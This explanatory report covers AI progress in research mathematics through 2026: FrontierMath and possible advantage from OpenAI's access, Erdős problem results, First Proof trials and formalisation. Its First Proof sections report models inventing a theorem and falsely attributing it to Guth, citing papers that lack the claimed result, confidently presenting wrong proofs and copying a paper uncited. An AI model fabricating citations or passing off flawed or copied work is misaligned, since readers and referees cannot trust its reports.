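OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see much of it, so its models may have had an unfair advantage. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in the base set and has all the solutions except about 50 that Epoch holds back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that an AI company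 was paying, and Epoch has acknowledged that it should have told them. Digital Applied reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should have done better on the 28. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones held back. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. These results show no sign of cheating, although samples this small could not rule out a modest advantage. Astra missed only one of 41 Tier 4 problems, which leaves less room for doubt because it must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch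 held back.

### A steadier picture from many tests combined

Any single benchmark can measure progress only within a narrow range of ability. Epoch's Capabilities Index tries to avoid this limit by combining many benchmarks. A statistical model uses all the scores together to estimate each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty. Because the tests overlap in the systems they cover, the model can place two systems on the same scale even if they have never taken the same test.

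GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this index in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) puts Astra at 166. Using data to December 2025, Epoch calculated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Reasoning models arrived during the faster period. The score rose 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, again about 15 points a year.

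This supports the claim that progress sped up in 2024, but not the claim that it jumped in 2026. The index can rise at a steady rate while Tier 4 scores rise sharply, because a steadily improving system may fail nearly every problem in a group of similar difficulty and then, within a year, solve nearly all of them.

The index is limited evidence about mathematics because it also covers other skills, such as programming, so the average could partly hide a sudden advance in mathematics alone. Barry and Lee give Astra 170 on a version restricted to mathematics and 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The rate also depends on the choice of scale. A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed number of theorems proved or hours saved, so a constant 15 points a year doesn't necessarily mean that usefulness grows at a constant rate.

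### Full marks and missing proofs

A benchmark is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Astra missed one Tier 4 problem in Epoch's test and soon afterwards solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). On September 29 GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 problems. The next model will score 41 whether it is slightly better or able to settle the deepest questions in mathematics, so these scores cannot show a discontinuity after September 2026.

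Benchmark scores can also hide differences in ability at the bottom of the scale. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored zero on Tier 4 in July 2025, though they could have differed greatly in ability.

Saturated tests are getting harder to replace. In May 2026 Burnham argued that designers of new reasoning benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four conveniences. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists these as text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who are still better than the AI.

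FrontierMath is easy to grade because it checks only final answers, not proofs. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers. A solver could work out the first few cases, get 1, 4, 9 and 16, notice that these are squares, and answer 1,000,000. That is correct and would earn full marks on an answer-only test, but the solver has not shown that the pattern continues. At the IMO the same submission would get at most one point out of seven. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post about o3's early scores, argues that restricting the test to problems with such easily stated answers was probably the main reason the scores looked better than the author's own experience with the model.

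A correct answer can also come from a shortcut that the problem's author did not foresee. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint. Finding it was useful research, but the problem was meant to test a different skill.

Astra scores much lower when it has to supply a proof for an unsolved problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems and a budget of $300 for each, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

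## What does the public record of Erdős problems show?

The Erdős problems have become the most closely watched record of AI results in mathematics, largely because one mathematician gathered them in one place. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, scattered thousands of questions through papers and letters, often with a cash prize attached. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he put a couple of hundred on a website, using ChatGPT to write the code, and kept adding more.

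Each problem has its own page, which shows a status such as "open" or "solved" and, since August 2025, has included a comment thread. The threads attracted amateurs as well as professors. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, posted progress on a problem about numbers with no repeated prime factor. Terence Tao said he had found a flaw, but after a quick exchange he agreed that the argument worked. When people later posted AI proofs, the same readers checked them, searched for earlier solutions and argued about what Erdős had meant.

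AI companies realised that the list could serve as an informal benchmark. It suits language models because the problems range from minor to very hard and are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models do comparatively well. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a 2026 survey of AI-assisted papers, lists 50 claims about open problems, 14 of which explicitly concern Erdős problems. The log therefore covers a large share of AI's claimed results, though only a small part of mathematics.

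### How the wiki sorts AI contributions

Tao started a wiki that sorts AI contributions to the problems by type. *From Solvers to Research* counted the entries in each category. The wiki's last data are from June 30, 2026, and nobody updates it any more.

| Type of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI with no significant human involvement, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| The same, but someone found comparable work afterwards | 24 |
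| The same, but building on work already known | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |
| AI-assisted literature search | 77 |
| Formalisation | 184 |
| Rewriting | 9 |
| Computation | 3 |

The categories in these counts overlap and mix full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, so 57 is not the number of problems that AI has solved alone. Contributors choose what to report, and the wiki does not record how many problems people tried without success. Entries can also change category when someone finds an older proof. This had already happened often by June, when readers had found comparable earlier work for 24 of the at most 81 problems in the first two rows (about 30%).

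The site's totals suggest that the pace increased. From January 2024 to August 2025, Bloom changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, between five and six a month. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke noted in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the site listed 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025, 685 of them open. When Quanta Magazine published its article in the second half of 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. The number of solved problems had risen by 145 since October 2025, or more than 10 a month. Part of that rise came from finding old solutions rather than new proofs, and Bloom may also have added some problems that were already solved.

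### The finds of autumn 2025

Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to check the literature. When he entered an Erdős problem, "it just told me there was a reference", he told Scientific American. He and Sellke, who was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, then searched for more such references. GPT-5 found published solutions to 10 problems that the site did not mark as solved, and notable partial progress on 10 others.

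Announcements made that October credited GPT-5 with solving the problems, but it had found other people's proofs. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. The searches were still useful because, as Sawhney and Sellke note, mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on Erdős problems that were already solved. Keyword searches can easily miss the existing proofs, which may use different terms and never mention Erdős. Literature searches like GPT-5's account for most of the first 100 or so problems that AI helped reclassify as solved.

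### Problem 124 and the missing hypothesis

In November 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean, proved a statement listed as Erdős problem 124. The proof was new rather than found in the literature, but the statement was missing a hypothesis, which made it much easier than the intended conjecture.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. When 1 is subtracted from each base, the reciprocals of the results must add up to at least 1, as they do here, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The solver must show that every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power used at most once.

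In the easy version, the solver may use the zeroth power of each base, which is 1. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the available numbers are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. No number exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1, so their sums include every positive whole number. The condition on the reciprocals guarantees this for any permitted bases, and the proof is only a few lines long. The harder conjecture also requires that the bases have no common factor. It allows only powers above some chosen exponent, which removes the 1s that filled the gaps, so this argument fails.

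Lean correctly certified the proof, but the proof answered the wrong question. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of open problems written in Lean, warns that a surprisingly easy answer may mean that somebody has misstated the problem.

### Problem 728, the first accepted new proof

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics before dropping out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that number 333 was, he believed, the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

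Their next success held up. Problem 728 concerns factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. It asks how large the gap k = a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·k!. There are easy examples with a huge gap if a and b can be much larger than n, so the solver has to keep both below n by a fixed proportion. The AI proof shows that the gap can be close to any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated the argument from Lean into ordinary mathematics:

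1. Choose n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. Write C(r, s) for the number of ways to choose s things from r. It is then enough to show that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).
2. One number divides another if no prime occurs more often in the first than in the second. A theorem of Kummer states that a prime p occurs in C(2m, m) as many times as there are carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, C(6, 3) = 20 = 2 × 2 × 5, and adding 3 to 3 gives two carries in base 2, one in base 5 and none in base 3.
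3. The digits of most numbers look random, so doubling them usually gives many carries. A choice of m can fail only if it gives too few carries for some prime, or if one of the k numbers after m is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime.
4. Between a large number M and 2M, these bad choices are too few to fill the whole range, so at least one m works for every prime at once.

Barreto posted a first solution on January 4, 2026. The site's wording of the problem was vague, and readers decided that he had solved only a weaker version of the problem. He asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument extended to the version they had agreed on, and by January 6 Aristotle had turned the answer into a Lean proof. The readers had clarified the question without suggesting how to answer it, so the result was autonomous. The user KoishiChan, who had found earlier proofs for several other AI claims,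 searched the literature and found none for this one.

Tao called the result a milestone and a sign that the tools had improved in recent months, but added that mathematicians had already proved similar results by similar methods. Carl Pomerance, whose 2015 paper took much the same approach, confirmed this on January 11. He said he could get a similar result by modifying his own argument with a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote up a slightly stronger version.

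By then AI systems had also solved problems 729 and 401. Readers noticed that both solutions followed from modifications of the argument for 728, so essentially one idea had solved three problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally regard the January solutions as low-hanging fruit. Another of the problems solved that month, 397, turned out to have been a question in the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

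### A new method for primitive sets

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. Problem 1196, a conjecture by Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi from the 1960s, concerns how large such a set can be, measured by the sum of 1/(n log n) over every n in the set. The conjecture is that if every member is at least x, this sum is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact statement and describes the solution.

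Unlike many problems on the site, this one had received serious attention. Jared Lichtman, a specialist in primitive sets at Stanford University, had proved a general bound in 2023 that was about 40% above the conjectured value, according to heise online's *Creative solution*. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes and wrote it up as a paper in another 30, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

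The proof uses a random walk that moves from a number to one of its divisors. At each step the walk divides by a power of a prime p, with probability log p divided by the logarithm of the current number. From 12 it can divide by 2, 4 or 3:

| Divide 12 by | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12, about 28% |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12, about 28% |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12, about 44% |

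The probabilities add up to 1 because the logarithm of a number is the sum of the logarithms of its prime factors, counting repeats. Every stop on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. From 12, for instance, it may pass through 4 or 6 but not both. The chances of visiting the different members therefore add up to at most 1.

The last step is to start the walk from very large numbers, chosen in suitable proportions. The walk then passes through a given n with probability close to 1/(n log n), and the approximation improves as n grows. Adding these probabilities over the primitive set gives the conjectured bound.

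A random walk of this kind is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on where it is now. Markov chains are standard tools, but nobody had seen how to use them on this problem. Tao said the proof revealed a previously undescribed connection between Markov chains and how whole numbers break into factors, and that this would matter well beyond the one problem. Alexeev and colleagues, a group of eight that includes Tao, Lichtman, Barreto and Price, used the method to prove a second conjecture, problem 1217. They also found a shorter proof of Lichtman's earlier result that the primes have the largest sum of any primitive set (problem 164).

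This is stronger evidence of progress than problem 728, since the proof gave specialists a method they went on to use. But people did much of the later work. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the solutions himself, and Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aristotle, which had formalised the proof for problem 728 in January, failed on the paper about primitive sets after tens of hours. The system presented in *LeanMarathon* succeeded.

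### What happened when Google DeepMind tried 700 problems

Nobody knows how many problems Barreto and Price tried before these successes, and the 80 minutes for problem 1196 does not include their failed attempts. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic run in which the number of problems attempted is known. Google DeepMind's team gave its AI system 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. An AI verifier filtered the answers, and experts then judged whether the remaining ones were correct and new.

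| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate answers that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
| Candidates that experts graded | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and a meaningful answer to the problem | 13 |
| Already solved in the literature | 8 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

More than two thirds of the graded answers were wrong, even though the AI verifier had approved them. Of the 63 correct ones, 50 solved the problem as worded but not as intended, much as Aristotle had done with problem 124. The five new solutions amount to 2.5% of the graded answers and 0.7% of the problems attempted.

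An announcement of five solved Erdős problems would give a very different impression. The number is also unsettled. Feng and colleagues lowered their count to five when they reclassified problem 935 as an independent rediscovery, and Quanta Magazine counts four. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without identifying the source. A literature search can reduce that risk but cannot rule it out.

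Dividing the 13 meaningful answers by the 700 problems would also give a misleading success rate, because the 13 include both proofs and answers found in the literature, and some of the 700 problems were not open. Failure in one run doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier.

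In May 2026 a separate Google DeepMind team reported that its most capable agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5%. That is more than three times the earlier rate, but the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the increase does not measure how much the systems improved. The second team tried only problems already stated in a formal language, which may have made its set easier. But people and AI systems had already solved some of the easiest problems by May, so those left may have been harder. Quanta Magazine gives the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem. If that applies to every problem the agent attempted, each success cost about $10,000 or more.

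### Neglected problems and hard ones

The successes were also concentrated among problems that few people had worked on. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. A problem from 1980 may have been open for more than 40 years without any specialist spending a week on it. An AI system that can solve only what a specialist could solve in a week would fail on a famous conjecture, but it might solve several decades-old problems on a list of 700 mostly neglected ones. A problem's age is therefore weak evidence of its difficulty unless people have tried hard to solve it.

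A search through a large list of problems finds the neglected ones first, so early successes can overstate how well the system will do on the rest. In January 2026 the recorded successes were mostly among the easier problems, and Tao thought that even moderately difficult ones might remain out of reach, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Within months, neglect could no longer explain every success. Lichtman had worked for years on primitive sets, the subject of problem 1196, before GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's best-known problems.

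## How did AI do on research problems that mathematicians chose as tests?

In 2026, several groups tested AI systems on problems fixed in advance and counted every failure. This is fairer than using Bloom's list of Erdős problems, where anyone can try an AI system and report only the successes. Success rates in the groups' tests ranged from 0% to 90%, partly because the problems and the rules differed so much.

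### Ten questions with encrypted answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published a test called *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), made up of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already answered each question with a proof of at most five pages, but had never put the answers online. They encrypted the answers and released them a week after the questions.

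This design avoided two weaknesses of the Erdős record. A system could not copy a proof from the web, and every question had a known answer, so nobody could blame a failure on an impossible question. But the design limited how difficult the questions could be. Most were lemmas, the smaller technical results that mathematicians need to prove a theorem.

The rules required a system to find a proof by itself, and the proof had to meet the standard of a published paper. People could not contribute mathematical ideas or even help isolate the core of a question. But participants ran their own systems, and the organisers neither enforced the rules nor graded the answers.

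### Why the February count ran from two to eight

Different people reported very different results for the same ten questions.

| Basis of the count | Questions out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Correct proofs by public models in the organisers' own trial | 2 |
| OpenAI's proofs that were probably correct, in the company's published account | at least 5 |
| The same, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki | at least 6 |
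| Answers by Google DeepMind's Aletheia that most of the expert graders accepted | 6 |
| Questions that any AI system had solved at least partly | up to 8 |

The lowest figure is two correct proofs out of ten. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports this result for GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, which confidently offered proofs for all ten questions. The highest figure, from Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, combines the successes of several systems and includes partial solutions.

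OpenAI used a model that it was still training and listed its solutions to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as probably correct. Pachocki also included problem 2. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six solutions he listed. Experts had worked alongside the model, which made it harder to say how much it had done alone. Pachocki called the attempt a "side-sprint" and said the method left a lot to be desired.

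The organisers could not settle how many problems had been solved either. According to Harvard's Mathematics Department, they found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check. A long proof may be sound except for one unexplained step. One specialist may be able to fill in that step from memory, while another considers it the whole difficulty of the problem. Without agreed categories, they will disagree about whether the problem was solved.

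### A second batch, with referees

For the next round the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which ran from May 28 to June 1. It again had ten questions, now with proofs of up to eight pages. Each contributor wrote down beforehand how hard the question was and what was new about the solution.

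The organisers also screened the questions by giving several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, up to 30 minutes on each candidate. None of these models solved any of the ten questions on the final list. The screening did not include the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro. The test was therefore harder for AI than an unscreened sample of similar lemmas would have been.

The four systems tested were GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt and three harnesses, which are programs that call a language model many times to propose, check and revise an answer. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Two or three referees read each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the editors chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as passes. An error was minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without checking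 the correction.

| System | Main model | Cost of the run | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186 | 6 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 | 5 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,014 | 1 |

Seven of the ten questions received at least one passing answer. Tao, who was a principal investigator on the UCLA system, cited this result in his essay on mathematics in the age of AI. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the total combines the successes of all four systems. The best single system, ProofCouncil, passed six. It submitted nothing for Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives the best result as "six or seven".

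GPT-5.5 Pro alone cost between $8 and $16 per question. ProofCouncil cost between $36 and $951, with the most spent on Problem 4, which no system solved. The extra computation helped on two other questions, which ProofCouncil passed at costs of $712 and $313 and GPT-5.5 Pro alone failed. Momus's low score is weaker evidence of its model's ability, because technical faults corrupted its run.

### What a pass meant

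How long a problem had taken mathematicians was a poor guide to whether AI systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four or five months of work on Problem 6, which is about lattices, but GPT-5.5 Pro wrote an essentially flawless proof for $11. Every system failed on Problem 4, a geometry question that Larry Guth had worked on for about two weeks, using only a third of his working time.

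Similar published work explains some of the successes. Problem 2 was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had recently proved. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three systems passed, all by adapting that proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line and reused its labels without citing it. The organisers said they would have flagged such a submission for plagiarism if a person had written it.

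A pass did not always require a complete answer. In Problem 3, several objects have weights that add up to 1, and one keeps each object with probability p, independently of the others. The question is for which p the total weight kept is always at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, one must keep at least two objects, because a single one weighs only a third. The probability of that is

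3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4, so the claim fails for this p. ProofCouncil ruled out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the claim for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as well as for another family of fractions. It missed a connection to a known conjecture, which had let the human authors prove the claim for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Nobody has a full answer, and the referees passed ProofCouncil's partial one as correct and new.

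ProofCouncil's best answer was to Problem 5, about the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed equation. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil used a different approach and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees judged the proof essentially flawless.

The failures were often hard to spot. The systems tended to write out routine steps in detail and say little about the difficult one, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claim. On Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth and deduced the answer from it. On Problem 5, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-specialist would have had trouble finding that error.

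### The October round

First Proof ran a third batch from October 2 to 5, 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages. This time a wrong answer could lose marks, so leaving a question blank could score better than answering it wrongly. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now based mainly on GPT-6 Astra, answered nine of the ten questions correctly for $1,888. Astra alone answered seven correctly for $36, under a third of what GPT-5.5 Pro had cost in the second batch. Each question had a correct answer from at least one system.

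First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists three other entrants. MerLean was a harness that called Astra and another OpenAI model. Siege, which Anthropic built around Claude Opus 5.5, left some questions blank. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. According to First Proof, Humanize cost about $2,000, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

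Citations had improved but were still a weakness. Reviewers found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

### Gowers's and Knuth's experiments

In May 2026 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, tested GPT-5.5 Pro on questions he had chosen in additive number theory, the study of sums of whole numbers taken from given sets. He contributed little to the mathematics himself, and he thought the result would make a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis. The model could build on earlier work by Isaac Rajagopal, so the experiment is better evidence that it can extend a line of research than that it can start one.

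The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote up a problem about directed cycles in a grid of m × m × m points. Each point has an arrow to the next point in each of three directions, and an arrow that leaves the grid re-enters on the opposite side. The task is to find a rule that, for every m above 2, divides the arrows into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once. For m = 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows, so each route uses 27 arrows.

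In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found a rule for odd m after 31 explorations, and Knuth then proved that it always works. Other models soon handled even m. Claude could test its ideas on small cases, as FunSearch could with cap sets, but this problem also required a pattern that holds for every odd m.

Both accounts show what the models could do with questions an expert cared about, but each describes a single episode, so neither gives a success rate.

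### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. It began in early 2026 with 14 problems. The contributing mathematicians rated in advance how much a solution would matter, which makes it harder to exaggerate or downplay a result's importance.

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Construct graphs that improve a bound in Ramsey theory |
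| Solid result | Construct surfaces of a certain kind with any number of singular points |
| Major advance | Find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries, called M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | Find an algorithm that tells whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

The contributors guessed that the best-placed mathematician would need between one week and ten years of full-time work to have a 50% chance of solving a given problem, but they stressed that such guesses might be worthless.

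A computer program checks each proposed solution, which is possible because the answers are hard to find but easy to test. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,633 takes longer than confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633. If a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the system submits an algorithm, and the checker runs it on some large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Success is strong evidence that the algorithm works for every number, but it isn't a proof. Like FunSearch, the method cannot handle problems that require a general proof, as most open problems do.

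At the launch, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but they showed little promise on the real problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and gave up. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the problems, a Ramsey-type problem about hypergraphs, which are networks where one link can join more than two points. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. Ramsey theory is the study of how large a structure must be before some pattern becomes unavoidable. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other.

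Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) presents its collection of problems as a "denominator" for AI results, but the collection does not yet give a reliable success rate. Epoch removes solved problems and adds new ones, and the total had reached 50 by September. Adamczewski and Bloom report Epoch's estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. In July, Epoch dropped two problems because their checking programs could have missed correct solutions.

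### Sixty-eight Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems for a benchmark designed to answer the complaint that most Erdős problems solved by AI had been obscure. He picked them from the 652 still open in August 2026 and required that a solution to any of them deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

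Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. Proofs had to be written in Lean, which made checking reliable but added a great deal of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which took 18 pages in ordinary form but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the proof used.

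Astra's two successes took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247. All the other attempts, by Astra and the other four models, ran out of budget. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, outside the official test.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
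| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which different selections always have different sums. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this.

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped all of them. The score of 3% therefore depends on the budget as well as on Astra's ability. With the higher budget, Epoch spent more than $220,000 on computation to get the five solutions, because it also paid for 172 failed attempts at other problems.

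The total has since grown quickly. Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, including the five from its own attempts. OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs settled many of them. This 25% share is not comparable with Astra's 3% success rate, because it combines everyone's successes, with no common limit on attempts or spending.

### Comparing the trials

In the table, a dash means that there is no comparable figure.

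| Trial | Date in 2026 | Problems | Human input | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof 1, public models | February | 10 | None | – | 20% |
| First Proof 1, OpenAI | February | 10 | Experts worked alongside | – | About 50–60%, disputed |
| Knuth's cycles | February | 1 | Knuth wrote the proof for odd m | – | – |
| Open Problems | From March | 14, later 50 | Varies | – | – |
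| Gowers's questions | May | – | Small | – | – |
| First Proof 2, GPT-5.5 Pro | May–June | 10 | None | $117 | 50% |
| First Proof 2, ProofCouncil | May–June | 10 | None | $3,186 | 60% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, Astra | September | 68 | None | About $20,000 | 3% |
| First Proof 3, Astra | October | 10 | None | $36 | 70% |
| First Proof 3, ProofCouncil | October | 10 | None | $1,888 | 90% |

The First Proof rows suggest rapid but fairly even progress. The score with a single public model rose from two in February to five in June and seven in October. But the questions changed each time, and there were only ten per round. Luck alone could explain the rise from five to seven, since a system with a constant 60% chance of solving each question would score five or fewer about 37% of the time and seven or more about 38% of the time.

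Screening may also have hidden some progress. The organisers kept the two February questions that public models had solved in advance, but the second batch included only questions that the models used for screening had failed to solve. If organisers screen each new test against the latest models, scores can stay level while the systems improve.

Astra scored 3% in September and 70% about a month later, but on very different problems. The September problems had resisted specialists for years and required Lean proofs, while the October questions had short known answers and allowed ordinary prose. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't measure how much AI improved in that month.

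FrontierMath Erdős is the only trial in the table that gave successive OpenAI models the same problems under the same conditions. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and Astra solved two. Astra's advance on those two is probably real, since it solved them in all ten attempts, including unofficial ones. But most of the problems were too hard for all the models, so the scores cannot show how much GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5, or whether Astra's gain was larger than the one before it. Running GPT-5.5 Pro on First Proof's October questions, without internet access, would be a better test of how fast the models are improving, because the model predates the published answers and the questions are within its range.

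## How much of a mathematician's routine work do AI systems now do?

Tests built from hard problems leave out much of a mathematician's weekly work, such as finding out what others have proved, writing code, checking calculations, filling in steps and rereading drafts. AI systems now help with all of these. They have advanced furthest in formalisation, where projects' dated public records make progress easier to track.

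### Searching, coding and checking

In 2023 Tao used GPT mainly to write code, organise his bibliography and format papers. By March 2026 he was also using AI to search the literature, draw figures, run calculations and test whether an approach was worth pursuing, according to *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), a post on a forum run by OpenAI. He still used it mostly for tasks whose output he could check quickly.

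Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. The use of AI they mentioned most often was learning techniques from unfamiliar parts of the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help him. AI now points him to the results he needs, which he then reads. Jeremy Avigad said that colleagues felt less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves theorems.

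Some interviewees had also used AI to solve a problem within a larger project. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez needed an example of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all change by the same rule) with special properties, and ChatGPT constructed one. He said such an example would have been very difficult to find even with a computer program.

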